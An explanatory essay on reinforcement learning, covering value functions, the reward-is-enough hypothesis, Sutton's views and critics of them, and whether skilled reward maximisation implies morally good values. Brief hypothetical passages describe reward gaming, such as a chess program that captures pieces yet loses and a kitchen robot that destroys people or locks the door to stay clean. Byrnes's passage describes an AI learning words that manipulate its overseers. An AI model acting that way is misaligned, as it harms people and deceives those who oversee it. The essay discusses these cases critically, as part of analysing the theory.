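# Reward maximisation, intelligence and good values in reinforcement learning

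## What reward, value and good values mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where reward is a number. Programs that learn this way have beaten the world's best players at backgammon and Go, and many of the field's methods began as ideas about how animals learn. Some of the field's founders hold that intelligence itself, in squirrels and people as well as in machines, is skill at collecting reward. This raises the question of whether a machine with a great deal of this skill would also have good values. "Value" is a technical term in reinforcement learning, and its meaning there is easy to confuse with its very different meaning in ethics.

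### The parts of a reinforcement learner

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, divides the world into an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which responds to each action with a new situation and a reward. One of its examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The agent is the program that decides whether the robot should search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to its base to recharge. The environment is the office, the people in it, and the robot's arm and battery, because Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. The reward is also part of the environment, even when a circuit inside the robot computes it, because the reward defines the task and an agent that could set its own reward would have no task left.

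The *reward* is the single number the agent receives at each step. The robot gets 1 for each can, −3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it, and 0 the rest of the time.

The *return* is the total of the rewards still to come, and it usually counts later ones for less. If R with a subscript stands for the reward at a given step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the return from step t onwards is

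Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a robot that picks up one can on each of the next three steps and nothing afterwards has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If γ were 0, only the next reward would count. Distant rewards count for more as γ approaches 1.

A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. For example, "search while the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy.

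A *value function* predicts the return to expect from a situation or an action under a given policy. For the robot, having a low battery far from the charger lowers the predicted return well before the robot loses any reward. A situation's value can be lower or higher than its immediate reward, as another of Sutton and Barto's examples shows. An agent moves at random over a five-by-five grid and loses 1 each time it bumps into the edge. One square gives a reward of 10 and then moves the agent to the bottom edge, where bumps are likely, so its value is only 8.8 with γ at 0.9. Another square gives a reward of 5 and moves the agent somewhere safer, and its value is 5.3. Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary, because values are predictions of rewards and would not exist without them. An agent still does better if it chooses actions by value, because the action with the highest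 immediate reward may lead to a situation where later rewards are low.

A *world model* is the agent's knowledge of what leads to what, excluding how desirable any of it is. For instance, the robot might have learned that one in five searches on a low battery ends with the battery flat. Sutton and Barto also let a model predict the next reward, but keeping knowledge of outcomes separate from knowledge of reward makes questions about values easier to think through.

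The remaining term, *final goal*, comes from philosophy and means what an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. The robot goes to its charger only because it can't collect cans with a flat battery. It is not obvious whether its final goal is the cans, the reward they bring, or something else. In the textbook picture, reward both teaches the agent and defines what it pursues. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx argues that these two roles are separate in natural agents. Calories reinforce a person's behaviour, for example, but the person may be trying to prove a famous conjecture about prime numbers. On this account, a biological reward signal is evidence about a deeper quantity that the mind tries to estimate and optimise. Something similar may be true of machines, so it is useful to have a separate name, *learned aims*, for the goals a trained agent actually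 pursues.

### McCarthy's definition of intelligence

These ideas connect to intelligence through a definition by John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" presumably excludes other things that help achieve goals, such as physical strength or wealth. McCarthy adds that people, many animals and some machines have intelligence, in varying kinds and degrees.

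McCarthy saw little value in definitions of this sort. In *Defining intelligence*, McCarthy (1983) called the exercise "not very fruitful" for the field because he thought the real work was to identify many separate mechanisms, such as tree search, pattern matching and logical inference. In 2007 he still said that intelligence is not a single thing.

His definition also leaves open what it takes to have a goal. According to Matuschak's reading notes (*Rich Sutton*), the computer scientist Richard Sutton, co-author of the textbook, addressed this problem in a 2016 essay with an answer borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this view, a system has a goal when an observer understands it better by its outcomes than by its mechanism. For example, it is useful for a resident to think of the thermostat as trying to hold a temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think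 about how it works.

Reinforcement learning offers a more definite way to write a goal down. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a conversation with Stephen José Hanson, Sutton argues that intelligence needs a goal and that reward is the modern way to formulate one. He concludes that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent, "almost by definition". Sutton (2023) makes the same two-step argument in the abstract of a talk at Stanford. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) quotes McCarthy's definition just before presenting reinforcement learning as its formal version. The argument relies on Sutton's reward hypothesis, that all goals can be well thought of as maximising expected cumulative reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) tries to specify the hypothesis's hidden requirements.

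The phrase "almost by definition" is reason for a little suspicion. If intelligence simply means skill at maximising reward, then skilled maximisers are intelligent by definition, and we can't yet infer whether such an agent would talk, plan or recognise a face.

This also doesn't tell us what goals the agent would have. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked what the reward function of a general learning agent would be, and Sutton replied that it "is arbitrary". He said the reward is winning for a chess player, might be nuts for a squirrel, and for animals in general is avoiding pain and acquiring pleasure. He would add a component for coming to understand one's environment better. McCarthy's definition is equally broad, since it doesn't limit which goals count.

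### A choice between two paths

Take an agent with one decision to make. If it goes left, it receives 1 and the episode ends. If it goes right, it receives 0, then 5 a step later, and then the episode ends. Let γ be 0.9. The value of going left is 1, and the value of going right is

0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5

An agent with accurate forecasts therefore passes up the immediate 1 and goes right.

An agent facing the same rewards might instead estimate the value of the right-hand path at 0.5. Even if it knows where the path leads, it compares 1 with 0.5, goes left, and gets a return of 1 instead of 4.5. This forecasting error can last, because an agent that never goes right never finds the reward of 5. Reinforcement learners therefore explore, sometimes taking an action that looks worse. If each trip to the right moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the return received, the estimate rises from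 0.5 to 0.9 and then to 1.26. After two such trips, the agent goes right without exploring, because its estimate for that path is now higher than 1.

If the sign of every reward is reversed, going left gives −1 immediately, and going right gives 0 at first and −5 a step later. The values become −1 and −4.5, so an agent with accurate forecasts goes left. It knows as much as before about where the paths lead and about the size and timing of the rewards, and it is just as competent, but it now makes the opposite choice. An onlooker who sees only that an agent went left cannot tell whether it forecast badly under the original rewards or forecast well under the reversed ones. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis make the more general claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, though an example with two paths is too simple to establish this.

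### What "good values" can mean

Someone who says this agent has good values may mean only that its forecasts of reward are accurate. In that sense, 1 and 4.5 are good values and 0.5 is a bad one. Sutton uses "right" in a related way when he tells Patel that in reinforcement learning "the right thing to do is the thing that gets you reward". People call a chess move right in the same way, without making a moral judgement.

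Or the speaker may mean that *the reward captures what its designer wanted*. Sutton and Barto regard this as critical and warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them and still lose the game. They also describe a robot in a maze that gets a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, without discounting, and never gets better at escaping. Its return is 1 whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand, so the reward does not favour speed. The usual remedy is to penalise each step, but that can also fail. In the two-path example, a penalty of 10 per step gives the left path a return of 1 − 10 = −9 and the right path a return of −10 + 0.9 × (5 − 10) = −14.5. An agent that predicts these returns accurately will go left, even if its designer wanted it to collect the 5.

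In the everyday sense, good values are *morally good aims*. If the 5 is the reward for emptying a pensioner's bank account, and the designer is a thief who wants that done, then an agent that has adopted this aim has a bad aim, even though it forecasts 4.5 correctly and the reward matches the designer's wishes. An agent can also have a good aim but inaccurate value estimates. If the 5 is for saving a life, an agent that aims to save it will still go left if it wrongly estimates the value of the right-hand path as 0.5.

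Patel was using "values" in the moral sense when he suggested, late in the interview, that people should give AI systems "prosocial values", roughly as parents try to do with their children. Sutton asked whether there are universal values that everyone can agree on. That is an ethical question, and an agent could not answer it by predicting reward better.

Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* reports a 2023 discussion in which Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas explored the idea that rewards govern people's sense of right and wrong. For example, someone who picks up their litter does so partly because other people approve. Such approval may well be part of how moral judgement develops, but that doesn't settle whether people approve of the right things. Taha notes that moral judgements vary a good deal between societies.

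### Three claims about reward

Three claims come up again and again in arguments about reward and intelligence, often in each other's company.

The *explanatory claim* is that the abilities called intelligence exist because they serve reward maximisation. Silver and colleagues propose this in their reward-is-enough hypothesis, which covers perception, language, social intelligence and the other abilities.

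The *component claim* is that an agent is competent to the degree that its value function is accurate, where competence means how well it can achieve goals across situations.

The *ethical claim* is that an agent that maximises reward well thereby has good values. This is interesting and contestable when "good values" means morally good aims, but would be close to a truism if it meant accurate forecasts.

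One can accept the explanatory claim and reject the component claim. Silver and colleagues say that their paper does not go into the nature of the agent, and Sutton told Hanson, in the AIhub conversation, that reward is enough "for the problem", not for the solution. Some solutions have no value function. Sutton and Barto describe evolutionary methods, which try out many fixed policies, keep the ones that collect the most reward, vary them at random and repeat. They think these methods are generally less efficient because they ignore what happens within each trial. But a policy produced this way could go right in the two-path example without the agent ever forecasting 4.5, and its ability would still exist because it served reward.

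The component claim does not imply the explanatory claim either. Suppose that some agents acquired language and perception through training on separate objectives, such as imitating speakers or labelling pictures, which is the kind of account that Silver and colleagues argue against. Among these agents, those with the most accurate value functions might still achieve their goals best, even though reward maximisation did not produce their language or perception.

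These two claims don't imply the ethical one. In the thief's version of the example, the agent's skill may exist entirely because it serves reward, and its competence may depend entirely on the accuracy of its forecasts, but it still empties the account. The ethical claim doesn't imply the other two either. In a world where every reward went to kindness and every successful maximiser became kind as a result, agents might still have learned language by imitation and might act on evolved policies without forecasting anything.

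*Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) compares reinforcement learners with hedonistic act utilitarians, who judge each act by the pleasure it produces. If reward were pleasure, and acting well meant only producing pleasure, an agent that was good at maximising reward would be partway to good conduct. It would still fall short because utilitarians count everyone's pleasure, while a reinforcement learner adds up only its own reward. It is also doubtful that reward is pleasure. Pleasure and pain often accompany reward, as Taha reports from the session with Sutton and Haas, but they are not the same thing, and an athlete in training may endure pain for a later reward.

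## The view that intelligence is reward maximisation

AI researchers have usually given each mental ability its own objective. A vision program learns to label photographs correctly, a language program learns to parse sentences or judge their sentiment, and theorists of social behaviour look for the equilibrium of a game, where no player gains by changing only their own strategy. Silver and colleagues propose that a single objective, maximising reward, could replace all of these. They think an agent that collects a great deal of reward in a complicated world will have had to acquire perception, language and social skill to do so. Lecturers at McGill University present the proposal to students as a thought experiment, which seems right because the paper offers examples rather than new experiments or proofs.

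### From a simple reward to many abilities

The argument is that collecting a lot of reward in a complicated environment, such as a forest or a household, takes a range of abilities. An agent that collects a lot of reward there must therefore have those abilities, even if nobody set out to teach them.

Suppose a squirrel's reward is relief from hunger. To keep its hunger low, the squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, choose where to bury them and remember where they are. It also has to mislead other squirrels about the hiding places so that they don't steal the nuts. A kitchen robot might be rewarded for cleanliness, as judged by a person who looks in now and then. It would have to recognise dirty utensils despite clutter and glare. It would also benefit from understanding language, since overheard conversation helps to predict the next mess, and from enough social skill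 to persuade young children to make less mess.

The third example has the most pointless reward, which is 1 for each round pebble the agent collects. The agent could gather some by wandering along a beach, but to collect as many as possible it might have to learn how tides move pebbles, use vehicles, persuade people to help, quarry rock and shape new pebbles from it, or build a corporation.

Silver and colleagues think this explains more than the older approach does. A researcher who trains a program to tell crocodiles from logs knows what the ability is, but the reward explains why an animal would have it, since animals without it get eaten. The single objective also explains why abilities work together, because they all developed to serve it.

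If getting a certain amount of reward requires an ability, then any agent that gets that much reward has the ability. The doubtful step is the claim that the reward requires it. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, points out that the robot could also keep the kitchen clean by destroying the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. Such a robot would still need perception and planning, probably more than a robot that washes up, so the example hardly weakens the general claim that reward requires abilities. But it does make it harder to tell from a reward which abilities an agent would use to get it. For example, a robot that could lock the kitchen door could keep the room spotless without language or tact.

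Many organisms also succeed without much intelligence. Silver and colleagues count reproductive success as one possible reward behind natural intelligence, yet Glukhov notes that plants make up the largest share of life on Earth by mass, with bacteria a distant second. The best reply is that the argument concerns agents that get close to the most reward possible, and that agents differ in capacity. A squirrel rewarded for collecting pebbles would still have only a squirrel's abilities. But then an agent's capacity must come from something other than the reward for pebbles.

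### The choice of goal

Silver and colleagues chose a deliberately silly example, the pebbles, to show that the choice of reward matters little. A squirrel would need much the same perception and movement if its reward were long life, freedom from pain or the number of its offspring. They conclude that the ability to generate intelligence "may often be orthogonal to the goal", meaning that many different goals could produce similar abilities.

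The paper therefore doesn't make the ethical claim. If anything, its argument counts against that claim, because it implies that an agent could become highly capable while pursuing almost any goal. The pebble collector learns to persuade people because they can help it get pebbles, and nothing in the argument gives it a reason to care what happens to them afterwards. Several of the paper's other examples of social intelligence are morally neutral at best, but would still count as successes of reward maximisation: the squirrel bluffs, a politician tailors language to win votes, and agents in competition learn to hide information.

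### A hypothesis about purpose and a conjecture about learning

The reward-is-enough hypothesis concerns what intelligence is for, and it applies to any agent, however it came to be good at maximising reward. Silver and colleagues also conjecture that powerful agents that learn by trial and error in rich environments will, in practice, develop general intelligence.

The hypothesis could be true even if the conjecture is false. Evolution might have produced every ability of the squirrel because it helped squirrels eat and breed, while a machine learning from scratch to collect pebbles might still show little intelligence after a billion years. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience a learner would need. They say that the speed of learning will depend on the environment, the algorithm and the algorithm's built-in biases towards some solutions, and that learning can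 be made to fail in specially constructed environments. Their evidence consists of game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and robot arms that learned to separate objects and adjust their grip while learning to pick things up. They acknowledge that these settings are far narrower than the natural world.

A common complaint about reinforcement learning is that it produces narrow agents. Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, argue that an agent optimised for one task's reward often struggles with tasks its training gave it no incentive to learn. Silver and colleagues would answer that the natural world presents many tasks. A fruit-eating animal may meet a new tree every day, or suffer an injury or a drought, so it has to apply old experience to new situations to keep eating. Sutton gave Patel a similar answer about game-playing programs that need separate training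 for each game. He said that for a person, chess and video games are different situations within one life.

This describes what a general learner would do without explaining how to make one. Sutton acknowledged in the same conversation that the field has no good automatic methods for transferring learning from one situation to another, and that when a system generalises well, it is because researchers tinkered until it did. He has not abandoned the conjecture, but by his own account an important part of the method is missing.

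### Goals, imitation and language models

Much of the recent argument about this view concerns large language models, which first learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of human text. Sutton thinks this is the wrong place to start. In the 2025 interview, he told Patel that having a goal is "the essence of intelligence" and that a system without one merely behaves. When Patel suggested that predicting the next token is a goal, Sutton disagreed, arguing that the predictor has no influence on the tokens that arrive.

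Sutton also argued that if a system has no goal, there is no right thing for it to say, and it has nothing to check itself against. He therefore rejected the common description of human text as prior knowledge on which a model can build. For him, prior knowledge is an early guess at the truth, which makes no sense where there is no truth to guess at. He also denied that language models have a model of the world. In his view, they predict what a person would say, not what will happen, and they do not change when a conversation takes an unexpected turn.

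The 2021 paper contains a milder version of this argument. Silver and colleagues accepted that imitating people might produce many human abilities, but doubted that it would go far beyond what people already do. They said that a large record of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show anyone how to build a nut harvester.

Sutton also thinks that imitation plays little part in animal learning. In a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he gave the example of a child learning to say "Paris". The child hears the word, but nobody can show it which muscles to move. Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton, added that if he moved his mouth and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does, he would make a very different sound. This is a good argument that children do not learn to speak from labelled examples of correct muscle movements. It is a weaker argument against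 imitation in the ordinary sense, since the child is still trying to copy a sound it heard from somebody else.

In the interview, Patel had raised a harder case from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting a seal in the Arctic takes so many steps that no individual could reason them all out, so the young have to copy their elders. Sutton agreed, but called copying a small addition to trial and error. He thinks that if researchers understood a squirrel, they would be close to understanding human intelligence. Patel wants to explain how people did things squirrels can't, such as reaching the Moon, and copying may be most of that explanation.

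Patel later argued in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that imitation and reinforcement learning are not so different. Each token can count as a very short episode, in which the model guesses and gets more reward the better its guess. This is formally correct, but it does not answer Sutton's objection. During this stage of training, a guess does not affect which text comes next, so it has no later consequences, and the discount factor could be set to 0 without changing anything.

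Sutton's claim that language models lack goals fits a model trained only to predict text much better than it fits the systems developers build from one. Developers go on to train many language models by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers to mathematics problems or for code that works. Patel said in the interview that a model which had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of getting problems right. Sutton partly agreed, saying that such systems can have the goal of finding a proof, but he considers mathematics closer to planning with known rules than to learning how the physical world works. Matuschak reports that Sutton's test for a goal, in a 2016 essay, is whether it helps an observer to think of the system as having one. A model searching for a proof meets that test.

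Patel thinks the more important question is whether imitation helps a system learn from reward later, and that it obviously does. A model that never produces a correct proof never gets the reward for one, and training on human text lets it produce some correct proofs. He compares this text to fossil fuels, which will run out but which people needed in order to develop solar panels. Sutton replied in the interview that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge, but that in practice they become attached to it and their methods lose to ones that learn from experience.

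By 2026 the two positions were closer. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning should work together. He called language models an amazing breakthrough and estimated that the skilled use of language makes up "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". Javed had no objection to training on text beforehand, but he complained that models mostly stop learning once people start using them. He acknowledged that a few coding tools update themselves from their users' data. Patel accepts that language models can't yet learn continually, need far too much experience and depend on a limited supply of human data. If language models reach general intelligence first, he expects the successors they build to follow Sutton's vision.

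One of Patel's arguments raises a more basic difficulty for the claim that reward explains these abilities. He says that language models have developed a deep representation of the world because their training gives them an incentive to. This resembles Silver and colleagues' argument about the squirrel, but with prediction as the simple objective and a vast collection of text as the rich environment. If Patel is right, many abilities may come from any sufficiently demanding objective, and reward is only one example. A defender could reply that people acquired language because it brought them rewards, and that language models learned it from human text. Silver and colleagues add that prediction alone gives a system no way to choose actions. Both replies seem fair, but they leave reward a smaller role in explaining how a machine comes to understand language.

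### Whether the hypothesis is trivial

Any behaviour maximises some reward, because we can define a reward that gives 1 for exactly that behaviour and 0 for anything else. A rock, for example, maximises the reward for staying put. If the hypothesis meant only that intelligent behaviour maximises some reward, it would be true but useless, because it would not distinguish intelligent behaviour from any other kind.

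Silver and colleagues anticipate this objection and say they mean something much stronger. A reward for grammatical sentences would trivially explain grammar, but they expect grammar to appear in an agent rewarded for getting food or pebbles, because talking to others helps it get them. This is a substantive claim, provided that we specify the reward before looking at the behaviour.

Identifying an animal's reward is much harder than identifying a machine's, which a programmer writes. In the AIhub conversation, Hanson described experiments from the 1970s on rats that had learned to press a lever for food. When researchers put a bowl of free food at the back of the cage, the rats ignored it and kept pressing the lever. They ate from the bowl when the lever was locked, but soon went back to see whether it was working again. Food was evidently not their only reward. Sutton replied that we don't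 know what our own rewards are, and that they probably include motives such as wanting to understand the world.

That may well be true of rats and people. But if one can add another reward whenever behaviour doesn't fit, no behaviour could count against the hypothesis. The 2026 paper *On the universal definition of intelligence* makes the same criticism of definitions that rely on internal rewards, which can explain observations but can't be measured directly. Glukhov finds the problem in economics too. A typical innovator can expect little or no personal gain from innovating, and most criminals would earn more in other work, so people don't simply maximise their income. One could add "calling" or "fulfilment" to an innovator's reward, but Glukhov doubts that anyone could then establish what the innovator is maximising.

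The cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, accuses Silver and colleagues of arguing in a circle. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence by reward maximisation. Roitblat compares them to the character in Molière who says opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. The criticism is fair to Sutton's "almost by definition" but less fair to the crocodile example, which gives a cause outside the definition and could turn out to be false.

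Roitblat has a stronger argument when he doubts that every ability exists because it was useful. He borrows an example from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. St Mark's Cathedral in Venice has triangular spaces between its arches, which are a by-product of building with arches, and artists made use of them for decoration. Some mental abilities may also have begun as by-products. To show that an ability did not begin this way, a defender of the reward-maximisation view would need evidence that it brought more reward when it first appeared. For most abilities, Silver and colleagues offer only a plausible story.

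### The comparison with behaviourism

B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist, tried to explain all behaviour, including speech, by the rewards and punishments that had shaped it. Glukhov argues that the reward-is-enough hypothesis is a modern version of this programme, with states and actions in place of stimuli and responses. Silver and colleagues say that reinforcement learning differs because its agents can build and use internal states. Glukhov answers that Skinner never denied that organisms have internal states, but thought they mattered less than the organism's genes and the history of its environment.

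Sutton told Hanson in the AIhub conversation that he had not studied the old controversy carefully, but that researchers in reinforcement learning plainly do study what goes on inside the mind. He is right about the field. Glukhov's comparison fits the 2021 paper better than it fits the field, because the paper sets aside the nature of the agent and explains abilities by the reward and the environment. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) leaves to future work whether reward produces the right kind of thinking as well as the right behaviour.

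A theory can resemble behaviourism without being wrong, so it matters why behaviourism failed. One of Noam Chomsky's objections, which Roitblat recounts in TechTalks, concerns a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner had to assume that the person had previously been rewarded for saying that word in response to some feature of the painting. But the person might equally have said "crooked", or suggested lunch, and Skinner could not identify the feature or the earlier reward in any of these cases.

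A reinforcement learner with a world model can suggest lunch because it predicts that lunch will follow, even if nobody has ever rewarded it for that sentence. Internal states therefore give Silver and colleagues a better answer than Glukhov allows. But this answer doesn't explain how a child learns to form sentences in the first place. Hanson pointed out that children keep saying "we go to the store" after their mothers correct them, and it is hard to say what reward eventually teaches them "went".

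### What designers build in

Roitblat's main objection is that reward can only select among things an agent can already do. A mouse in a cave will not learn to fly and navigate by sonar like a bat, whatever the reward. Evolution gets new possibilities from mutation and the mixing of parents' genes. He argues in TechTalks that artificial agents get theirs from their designers, who often fail to notice how much they have supplied.

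Roitblat gives two examples from earlier research. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland presented a neural network that learned the past tense of English verbs, apparently by a general learning method. Joel Lachter and Thomas Bever showed that the network's coding of word sounds already contained the information it needed. The behaviourists' pigeons had a similar advantage, since a pigeon in a dark box will peck at a lit disc even without a reward. Roitblat makes the same point about AlphaZero, whose designers gave it the rules, a search method and a fixed format for positions and moves. He concludes that a generally intelligent agent would have to work out for itself how to represent a problem, and that reward alone cannot make it do so.

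The first reader to comment on the article gave the good reply that neither Skinner nor Silver and colleagues assume a brain starts out blank. Survival and reproduction shaped the structures that animals are born with, so a kind of reward explains those too. Silver and colleagues note that a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn. They expect such knowledge to come from evolution in animals and from design in machines. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defends the hypothesis and makes a similar allowance for a minimal set of components that designers build in or the agent learns.

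This reply works better for animals than for machines. The designers of a game-playing program were not maximising the program's reward when they decided how it should represent the board. Roitblat's objection therefore leaves the hypothesis about the purpose of intelligence largely intact, but it weakens the conjecture that a trial-and-error learner could develop intelligence by itself.

Sutton and Javed treat the problem as solvable but not yet solved. Javed told Sequoia Capital that current systems lack the ability to form new abstractions and plan with them, as elite athletes do when they invent names for the small movements they practise. Their proposed remedy includes a method called continual backprop. A neural network normally gets its random starting values once, before training begins. Continual backprop keeps adding new units with random values, and further training tests whether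 they are useful. This provides a source of new possibilities, much like the one Roitblat says is missing, although adding random units falls far short of finding a new way to think about a problem.

### One reward and many parts

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew and colleagues dispute that one number can represent every goal. Even if it can, it may not be a good signal for training every part of a brain. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain learns with AI safety in mind, argues this in his essay *Reward Is Not Enough*, which has the same title as Glukhov's paper.

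Byrnes asks the reader to design the brain of a songbird, which has to learn to sing and decide how much time to spend practising rather than looking for food. If the reward rises with the quality of the song, the beginners who most need to practise won't. For example, if quality runs from 0 to 1 and an hour of foraging gives a reward of 0.5, a bird whose song scores 0.1 will go foraging. If worse singing brings a higher reward, the bird will practise but learn to sing badly. Rewarding improvement also fails, because a bird that improves slowly gets little reward and gives up. According to Byrnes, evolution solved this by sending different reward signals to different parts of the brain. The part that controls the song gets more reward for better singing, and the part that allocates time gets more reward for practising when the song is bad.

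An ideal reinforcement learner would not need two signals. If it knew that practice would raise its score to 0.9 for the rest of its life, and its discount factor were close to 1, it would accept a low reward now, like the agent that passes up 1 to get 5 later. A young bird has never sung well, so it cannot make that forecast. The bird's case is therefore stronger evidence about what a real brain can learn from one signal than about what a perfect maximiser would do. Silver and colleagues also note that an agent's internal reward may differ from the goal it serves, so they could describe both of the bird's signals as means to a single end.

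Byrnes's second case is about perception. Ned is camping in the Australian outback when he hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. If his brain responds to bad events by adjusting every connection that contributed to them, he becomes less keen on camping in the outback, which is sensible. But he also becomes less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and less likely to recognise a spider when he sees one. An agent whose perception learns from reward like this ends up seeing what it would like to see. Byrnes argues that brains avoid this by training much of their sensory processing on prediction instead.

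Sutton agrees with much of this. He told Patel that an agent learns its model of the world by seeing what follows its actions, that the model is "not learned from reward", and that reward is a small but crucial part of what the model has to predict. Silver and colleagues likewise say that an effective agent may learn from signals other than reward if this helps it get more reward later.

The dispute is partly about what "enough" means. Byrnes thinks Silver and colleagues blur the difference between evolution, which selects for reproduction over many generations, and the learning an animal does from reward in its own lifetime. If they mean evolution, he finds the claim trivial, since evolution produced humans. If they mean that all learning within a lifetime comes from one reward signal, he thinks the claim is mostly false of brains. He expects them to answer that a system with several kinds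 of learning is still a reinforcement learner, just a more sophisticated one. He would accept that answer but says the paper gave him a different impression.

"Trivial" is a little harsh. Human evolution shows that selection for reproduction can produce language, but this happened only once, and it can't show that a reward for collecting pebbles or cleaning kitchens would do the same. Byrnes is right, though, that the paper becomes easier to defend the more kinds of learning the agent is allowed to use, and that "reward is enough" then describes less of how the agent works.

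Byrnes's last example is an AI system trying to invent a better solar panel that also has to tell people what it is doing. If one reward trains both its planning and its speech, it may learn to choose words that get the panel built, including words that manipulate the system's overseers. He would prefer a separate reward for clear and honest communication, with no credit for progress on the panel.

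## The view that competence is the quality of an agent's value estimates

The reward-is-enough hypothesis concerns what intelligence is for, not how an agent works internally. Sutton also thinks that agents collect reward mainly by predicting it, so becoming competent is mostly a matter of learning a good value function. The strongest version of this view is the component claim, that an agent is competent to the degree that its value function is accurate.

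### Hedonism with foresight

*Examples and Videos of Markov Decision Processes (MDPs) and Reinforcement Learning*, an unsigned set of lecture slides on a University of North Carolina at Charlotte website, states the view as "Value systems are hedonism with foresight". A value system here is the part of an agent that learns and stores its value function. The same slide adds that value systems are a means to reward, although people care more about values than about rewards.

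The line is probably Sutton's, because the same slide includes the claim that all efficient methods for solving sequential decision problems learn or compute value functions as an intermediate step. Sutton used almost exactly that sentence in *Creating Human-level AI*, a signed set of slides from 2015. But the Charlotte slides belong to another teacher's course and name no author, so it is safer to judge Sutton by the signed slides. There he compares reward to pleasure and pain, and says that predictions of later reward guide people's actions. This is why people do unpleasant things for later pleasure and turn down pleasures that will hurt them in the end.

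If every motive is a forecast of basic rewards such as food and sex, then science and love are only means to those rewards. De Font Reaulx points out that people have long found this implication of psychological hedonism hard to accept. The component claim that competence consists in forecasting reward does not depend on hedonism, though, because the reward could be anything.

In their textbook, Sutton and Barto call the central role of value estimation "arguably the most important thing that has been learned about reinforcement learning". Their reason is that the environment gives rewards directly, while the agent has to estimate and re-estimate values from everything it observes over its life. They say that *almost* all the methods they consider depend on estimating values efficiently, which is a weaker claim than Sutton's about "all efficient methods".

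Sutton also treats the value function as only one part of the agent. *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (Sutton, 2022) describes an agent with parts for perception, decision-making, internal evaluation and a model of the world. Evaluation differs from the other parts because the agent uses it to judge whether they are working. Sutton explained this to Patel with chess. A player who captures a piece becomes more confident of winning, and this rise in confidence reinforces the capture long before the game ends. Without it, a player who won after sixty moves would have little idea which ones had helped.

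The strongest case for the component claim is that a perfect value function makes every choice easy, and that even an imperfect one gives the agent something to learn from before a distant reward arrives. Some mathematics supports both points.

### Learning a guess from a guess

An agent cannot look up the value of its situation, because the value depends on rewards that have not arrived. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman and set out in Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, gets round this by tying each value to the values one step later. For an agent that always acts in the best possible way, it is

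v\*(s) = maxₐ E[Rₜ₊₁ + γv\*(Sₜ₊₁)]

The value of a situation s is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next situation, averaged over chance (the E), if the agent takes the action a that makes this average largest.

Sutton, in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, a tutorial from 2015, gives an example small enough to check by hand. There are two situations, A and B. In A, the agent can collect 10 and stay where it is, or pay 10 for a four-in-five chance of moving to B. In B it can collect 40, but then has a four-in-five chance of landing back in A. With γ at 0.9, the optimal values come to 133.77 for A and 166.23 for B. An agent in A can compare its two actions:

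collect: 10 + 0.9 × 133.77 ≈ 130.39

pay: −10 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 166.23 + 0.2 × 133.77) ≈ 133.77

The agent should pay. It only had to look one step ahead to work this out, because the values of A and B already include whatever happens later if it keeps choosing well. It can repeat this calculation at every later step. Choosing the action with the highest total is called acting greedily, and an agent that acts greedily on the true optimal values acts optimally.

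This requires discounting, or some other reason to finish quickly. In the textbook's undiscounted maze, every square from which the agent can reach the exit has a value of exactly 1, so even an agent that knew these values perfectly could wander for ever.

An agent can learn its value estimates by temporal-difference learning, which corrects each prediction using the next one. Sutton's 1988 paper on the method gives the example of a weather forecaster predicting whether it will rain on Saturday. Suppose the forecaster puts the chance at 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A temporal-difference method moves Monday's forecast towards 75% as soon as Tuesday's is made, whereas the obvious method waits until Saturday and then corrects both. Sutton argued that temporal-difference methods use less memory and usually learn faster from the same experience. He traced them back to Arthur Samuel's checkers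 program from the 1950s, which adjusted its evaluation of each position using its evaluation of the next.

The rule for a single update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where s′ is the next situation and α is a step size that controls how far the estimate moves. The part in square brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the agent expected and what it now expects after taking one step.

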